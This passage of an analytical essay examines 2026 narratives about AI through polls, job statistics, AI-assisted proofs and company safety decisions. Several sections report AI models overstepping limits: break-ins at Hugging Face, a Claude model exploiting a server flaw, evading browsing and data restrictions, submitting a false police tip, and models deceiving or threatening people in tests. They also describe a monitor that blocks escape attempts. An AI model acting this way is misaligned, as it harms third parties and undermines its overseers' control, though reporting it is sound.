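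### What the polls found

The Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 American adults in June 2026 about the growing use of AI in daily life and published the results in August. Tangermann (2026) reports in *The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image* that 52% were more concerned than excited, up from 37% in 2021, and that 71% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next two decades, while 5% expected it to increase them. For the first time, more than half of people under 30 were more concerned than excited.

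Tangermann concludes that concern is "skyrocketing" and that the more people see of AI, the less they trust it. Pew's surveys from the years in between don't fit that description. The figure rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, so nearly all of the increase came within nine months of ChatGPT's release. That was before Build American AI existed and about three years before Coxon resigned. Those months also included the pause letter, the statement on extinction and heavy news coverage, and the poll can't separate their effects either.

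Other polls also show that the public is wary. AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, found in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) that 64% of American adults held that view, including majorities in both parties, while 8% said AI was developing too slowly. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, November 2026) bases its conclusion on a comparison of five surveys. A single poll's result can depend on its wording, but five differently worded questions are unlikely to err in the same direction. One of those polls, by Quinnipiac in September, found 73% somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. That figure includes people who were only "somewhat concerned", which is an easy answer to give, especially in the month of Coxon's warning.

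Polls clearly show growing opposition to data centres, but they differ on its level, which shows how much a question's wording can matter. Rijo reports polling in which 75% of voters opposed having one nearby, up from 42% a year earlier. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) describes the same swing, from cautious optimism to a largely negative view. Annenberg put opposition among adults at 61%, and a Reuters/Ipsos poll cited by NPR found that two-thirds of Democrats and half of Republicans would oppose a data centre in their community.

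Americans' views of AI aren't typical of the world. In its 32-country *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, the polling company Ipsos found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI and people in Europe and North America more nervous. Piper and Pearman found a similar contrast in news coverage, but the coverage may not be the cause. People in fast-growing economies may have better reasons to expect to benefit from a new technology. Ipsos usually surveys people online, so in poorer countries it mostly reaches richer, more urban people.

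### Why a trend can't credit or acquit a campaign

Suppose that Build American AI advertises in Ohio all autumn, and support for data centres falls from 40% to 36% there but from 41% to 33% in similar places without the ads. The ads may have halved the decline, although the group's critics would say it had wasted its money. Conversely, concern may rise during a safety group's campaign because of something in the news, and the group will be tempted to take the credit.

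*AI Reputation in Media* (Doglu, 2026) summarizes a count by CARMA, a media measurement firm, of 3,481 articles from 44 markets between July and September 2026. Of these, 41% described AI as a risk or harm, up from 28% in 2025. Much of the coverage concerned an incident in July, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Positive articles fell from 47% in the first half of the year to 32%, while balanced ones rose from 12% to 32%. If the remaining articles were negative, their share also fell, from 41% to 36%, which would mean that journalists had become less enthusiastic about AI but not more hostile to it.

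Sponsors also choose to advertise where a fight is already under way. More than half of the $173 million spent on data-centre ads went to Ohio, Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania. Comparing those states with states without such a fight would mix up the effect of the ads with the reasons for buying them.

A better test would stagger the advertising. A sponsor randomly assigns, say, 20 television markets to see the ads in either September or October. At the end of September, pollsters ask people in both groups the same questions. Because the order is random, national news should affect both groups alike. The political scientists Alan Gerber, James Gimpel, Donald Green and Daron Shaw did something similar in Texas in 2006, when Governor Rick Perry's re-election campaign let them randomize when and how heavily its television ads ran. The ads strongly affected voters' preferences, but most of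 the effect faded within about a week. A poll taken a month after such a campaign could find no effect even though the ads had worked.

If the sponsor won't choose at random which markets see the ads, researchers can pair each market that saw them with one that didn't but had similar past opinions, electricity prices, party loyalties and numbers of planned data centres. They can then compare how opinion changed in each. This method is weaker than random assignment because two markets can match on all these measures and still differ in something that led the sponsor to pick one of them, such as angry coverage in a local newspaper.

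Campaigns are likely to have small effects on public opinion, so the surveys that measure them have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of three percentage points, researchers would need roughly 4,400 respondents in each group, and more in practice because neighbours tend to think alike. A panel, in which the same people answer before, during and after a campaign, needs fewer respondents because accounting for each person's earlier answer removes much of the noise. It also shows who changed their answer, which two separate polls can't. However, some members drop out, and being asked about AI every month may make the rest pay more attention to it than their neighbours do.

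Because both sides are advertising at once, a study would need to compare places that saw only the industry's ads, only the critics' ads, both, or neither. Researchers could then find out whether opposing stories cancel out during ordinary television viewing, which the survey experiments couldn't test. Build American AI and the Future of Life Institute both decide where and when their ads run, so each could randomize its half of the study. They would also have to agree in advance to publish the result, even if it showed that their ads hadn't worked.

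## Comparing the stories with what happened

A well-designed study of advertising could show which story about AI people came to believe, but not whether it was true. That requires comparing the story's claims with what happened afterwards.

Most narratives combine claims that need to be assessed in different ways. One example is "Companies are replacing junior staff with AI, most office jobs will be gone by 2035, and the people who own the machines owe everyone else a living." The first part is a factual claim that researchers can test now with labour statistics. The second is a prediction that nobody can prove wrong before 2035, though evidence can make it more or less plausible in the meantime. The third is a value judgement, which statistics can't refute and which could be right even if the other two claims were false.

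In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) divide arguments more finely. They had language models break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI between 2018 and March 2026 into premises, and label each one as a current fact, a forecast, a causal belief, a definition or a value. The guests left about 43% of the values unstated, but only 9% of the facts, so anyone who checks only what people say outright will miss many of the values. Definitions need checking too, since two people can agree about everything a chatbot does and still disagree about whether it "lies".

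Predictions about AI are hard to score because making them can change the outcome. A warning may lead to precautions that prevent the disaster, so a prediction that fails wasn't necessarily foolish at the time. A warning may also help cause what it describes. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports a possible example.

### One critic's judgements, eighteen months later

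*AI Narrative Breakdown* (Rehak, 2025) examines what a dozen popular narratives about AI assume, whether research supports them and what their political implications are. Rehak, who works at the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, presented the paper in June 2025 and posted it again in January 2026, though many of its examples date from 2023. Since he is correcting other people's narratives, his own judgements deserve the same scrutiny.

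| Rehak's judgement | Kind of claim | How it looks in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Every existing AI system is useful only for a specific kind of task | Fact | Wrong. Claude models prove theorems, write software and fill in forms on websites |
| Language models can only mimic the texts they learned from | Fact | Wrong. They have found proofs and counterexamples that nobody had published |
| "General purpose" is a misleading marketing term | Fact and definition | Hard to defend, for the same reasons |
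| AI can't lie or manipulate | Mostly definition | In tests, models have deceived and threatened people. Whether that is lying depends on whether lying requires a mind |
| Jobs change gradually and almost never vanish suddenly | Fact and prediction | Consistent with the evidence so far |
| We should expect neither salvation nor extinction | Prediction | Open, but with weaker support than it had |
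| No AI system is neutral, because people choose its goals and data | Fact | Still right |

Several of the mistakes have the same source. Rehak divides AI into narrow systems and a hypothetical general kind that would have consciousness and emotions. Neither category fits a system that does many kinds of work but, as far as anyone knows, feels nothing. FrameWorks' definition of AI has the same gap. Rehak then treats the lack of a mind as a limit on what the system can do.

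His judgements about goals have lasted better. Like Watson and colleagues, he argues that people have to choose between accuracy and fairness. For example, software that grants credit by income reproduces the pay gap between women and men. He also points out that AI can cut the cost of cooling a data centre, which may make it profitable to build more and so raise total energy use. Nothing that happened in 2026 makes either argument obsolete.

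### Can AI only imitate?

Rehak wrote that language models are for mimicry and that "nothing else is possible with this technology". Mathematics is a good place to test this claim, because a model can't copy a proof that doesn't exist yet, and a computer can check a finished one.

In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, announced that he had used Claude to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old problem, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. In August somebody at Anthropic asked Claude to try the Riemann hypothesis. This 1859 conjecture predicts where a particular function equals zero, which determines how closely the prime numbers follow their expected pattern. Claude failed, but Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports progress on a related problem. Mathematicians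 had proved that at least 41.6% of the zeros are where the hypothesis predicts, and Claude raised this to 67.2%. James Maynard of Oxford told Scientific American that the result seemed to supply a "new real idea". The magazine also said that the hypothesis itself was "no closer to being solved".

Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November, found by working with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) explains how outsiders tested it. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two independent programs confirmed that the theorem it proves is the Riemann hypothesis rather than a similar statement, and several proof checkers, written by different people, accepted the argument. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*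 (Sutherland, 2026) adds that the main theorems depend on only three standard axioms.

Such checks are valuable when the news comes from an interested party, because nobody has to trust that party to accept the theorem. Anthropic had made its stock market debut only the day before the announcement, according to a photo caption in Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026). The checks also count against Rehak's claim that accuracy can't easily become a criterion for a language model's output. Accuracy is already a criterion in Lean, because the checker rejects any step that doesn't follow.

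Defenders of the imitation story can reply that Claude didn't do the work alone, because Alpöge was involved. That is true, but an assistant that could only repeat old texts would have been little use to him. They can also reply that Claude just recombined what it had read. Mathematicians do this too, and if recombination can settle a question that had been open for 167 years, we can no longer infer what AI can't do from the fact that it imitates.

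The claim that AI cannot do original intellectual work is false. But Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, suggests that this ability may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, and that models may still struggle to plan a wedding. Wedding plans and essays on ethics can't be verified by a proof checker, and how well AI does original work where nobody can check the answer is still an open question.

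### Is AI already destroying jobs on a large scale?

In March 2024, Jack Kelly reported in Forbes that the payments company Klarna said its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 people. In May 2025, Dario Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years. People who say that mass job destruction has already begun often treat statements like these as national statistics, although Klarna was describing only its own operations and Amodei was making a prediction that could still come true as late as 2030.

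National studies have had mixed results. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026), three Stanford researchers, found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, though they titled their paper *No Widespread Displacement*. The Banque de France, in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026), found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026), and hiring of young Canadians had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

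These findings can be reconciled, because an employer can stop recruiting graduates without dismissing anyone. Young applicants may then suffer while the size of the workforce hardly changes. But the Canadian result makes it less clear that AI is the cause. If hiring falls in exposed and unexposed jobs alike, something else, such as a weak economy, is probably responsible for much of the decline. On present evidence, the large-scale claim is wrong, but it is plausible, though unproven, that AI is making it harder for some young people to start their careers.

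The job-loss story also involves a value judgment that these studies can't test. Koçak and colleagues compare Sam Altman's remarks on the podcast with those of the investor Ray Dalio. Both expect AI to eliminate jobs. Altman thinks the change will lead to a richer society and is no cause for concern, while Dalio calls it an emergency because the gains will be unequal. They disagree partly about economics and partly about what society owes people who lose from a change that is good on average, such as a 23-year-old who can't find a first job even if total employment doesn't fall.

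### Is the talk of danger just marketing?

On 11 September, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Sam Altman had talked to staff about asking rival companies to join a voluntary pause. OpenAI had meanwhile stopped accepting new customers for its $200 subscription because it was short of computing power. The headline expresses a common suspicion, which Hanna and Bender have held for years, that AI companies exploit fears about AI for their own benefit.

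The suspicion could mean that companies don't believe their own warnings, that they profit from them, or that the danger isn't real. OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is mainly evidence about the first of these. In August it said it had paused some training for two weeks. Fortune (2026) reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety. It also reported that an unreleased model called Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk, at which company policy required a pause. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says the company paused again from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, September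 2026).

A company that only wanted to sound powerful could have issued the warnings and still released the product. Giving up a planned release costs money, so it is better evidence of sincerity than an interview.

It doesn't rule out other motives. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September, less than a month after announcing the first pause. Pausing training can also free computers for paying customers, which is useful to a company that is turning customers away. Nobody has shown that this was the reason. A reputation for caution may also please regulators. Most of what the public knows about the failed tests comes from OpenAI itself.

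A company can also believe a warning and profit from it, just as a locksmith can profit from a sincere worry about burglars. So these decisions were probably not just marketing, though they may well have been good for business. Neither the companies' motives nor the insiders' resignations establish how dangerous the models are.

### Do the companies have the risks in hand?

Companies tell a reassuring story as well. In April 2025 OpenAI promised in its *Preparedness Framework* not to release models with "High" capabilities until it had "sufficiently minimized" the risks. OpenAI's leaders decide when the risks meet that standard, and they can reject their safety group's advice, though a board committee oversees them. In a pilot risk report the same year, Anthropic argued that its summer 2025 models posed no significant risk of autonomous actions that would contribute to a catastrophe.

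Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of behaviour on real websites. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form that it should have left alone, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own browsing tool. Some of the sites belonged to American federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic says the impact was minimal, but it doesn't name the organizations, partly at their request, so outsiders can't check most of this account.

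Outsiders can check one case, in which a Claude model submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The site marked the tip as spam and the harm was small, which supports Anthropic's word "minimal". But the police called Anthropic's two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026).

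Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found the three break-ins that the company disclosed in July. The scan missed a fourth, from January 2026, which staff found only in August while preparing transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator. Staff then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Dividing four by 481 million doesn't give a useful incident rate, because the search was deliberately broad and included many transcripts in which the model had no internet access to misuse.

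These cases count against the broader story that companies know what their systems are doing and can stop them before they affect strangers. They don't refute Anthropic's narrower 2025 claim, which was about catastrophes and earlier models. The public knows about most of these cases because Anthropic looked for them and published what it found. It therefore deserves more trust than a company whose record is cleaner because it never searched its transcripts.

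### Is extinction likely?

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI that is asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis and turns the solar system into computers to do it. After Alpöge's announcement, Eliezer Yudkowsky called the proof "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI", as Williams reports. Claude helped to prove the theorem without behaving like the AI in Bostrom's story. Bostrom was imagining a far more powerful machine, so this doesn't refute him, but it shows that a system can have the mathematical skill without causing the catastrophe.

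Evidence from 2026 bears on the question but doesn't settle it, and the podcast study helps explain why. Koçak and colleagues paired every optimistic argument about existential risk with every pessimistic one and looked for the root of each disagreement. On average, 40% of the roots were beliefs about causes, 26% were forecasts, 19% were current facts and 11% were values. The guests of one podcast aren't a representative sample of experts, and the models that sorted their arguments include some made by Anthropic and OpenAI. But if the pattern holds, another incident report will change few minds by itself, because people disagree mainly about what such incidents lead to.

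The study's main example is a comparison of the computer scientists Yann LeCun, who thinks the risks are manageable, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks permanent control is impossible. They disagree about three things, and events in 2026 have something to say about each:

- **Will abilities grow slowly enough for safety work to keep up?** Progress surprised even specialists. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Skilled forecasters gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the million-dollar Millennium problems by the end of the year. This favours Yampolskiy.
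- **Do countermeasures follow new dangers?** They did in 2026. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test and alerts a person. This favours LeCun.
- **Can people recover from a failure?** They have recovered from every one so far. Yampolskiy's point is that an existential failure would be the exception, and a record of small failures can't show whether one is coming.

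The passing of time won't settle the matter soon either. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger has estimated the risk of extinction over the next decade to be at least 10%. If it were 10% and spread evenly, the chance of getting through any one year would be about 99%. Getting through 2027 would therefore do little to show whether the risk was 10% or zero. Estimates like Hubinger's are judgements, not measured rates. The claim that extinction is likely goes beyond the evidence. So does Rehak's flat statement that nobody should expect it, particularly since he wrote it believing that language models could only mimic.

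### Wrong stories with a point, and true ones with people missing

Rehak's mistakes about what AI can do don't weaken his complaint about what the popular stories leave out. He lists badly paid data work in poorer countries, personalized surveillance, companies' use of other people's creative work, and the growing power of a few firms. None of these problems depends on AI being a mimic. The concentration of power gets worse if he was wrong, because a machine capable of original research gives the company that owns it more power than a mimic would.

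An accurate story can still leave out important facts. OpenAI announced in September that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for moving fluids. The AI used an approach called forcing, which came from the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Someone who says only that AI solved the problem isn't saying anything false, but is leaving out the people whose idea it used.

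Different accounts of the Riemann proof leave out different people. News headlines credited Anthropic's employee, Alpöge, and its AI, Claude. In their statement, the Lean and Mathlib communities congratulate Alpöge and don't mention Claude. They do note that the proof builds on Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics that many people wrote over several years. Few newspaper readers will have heard of those contributors, and fewer still of Alessandro Maria Masullo, who had shown colleagues a 900-page draft proof, written without AI, months before Alpöge's announcement. Mathematicians are still checking his draft.

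The success story can also leave out understanding, which mathematicians care about. In *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (Quanta Magazine, April 2026), Akshay Venkatesh of the Institute for Advanced Study worried that mathematicians could lose the direct experience of understanding mathematics. Alpöge himself felt some of this, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*. He called the proof "a loss of a principal guiding light", though he also saw it as a dawn for science. The proof runs to more than 250,000 pages. Computers have confirmed that it is correct, but mathematicians can't yet say whether it contains ideas they can use elsewhere, and finding such ideas was one of the main reasons they wanted a proof.
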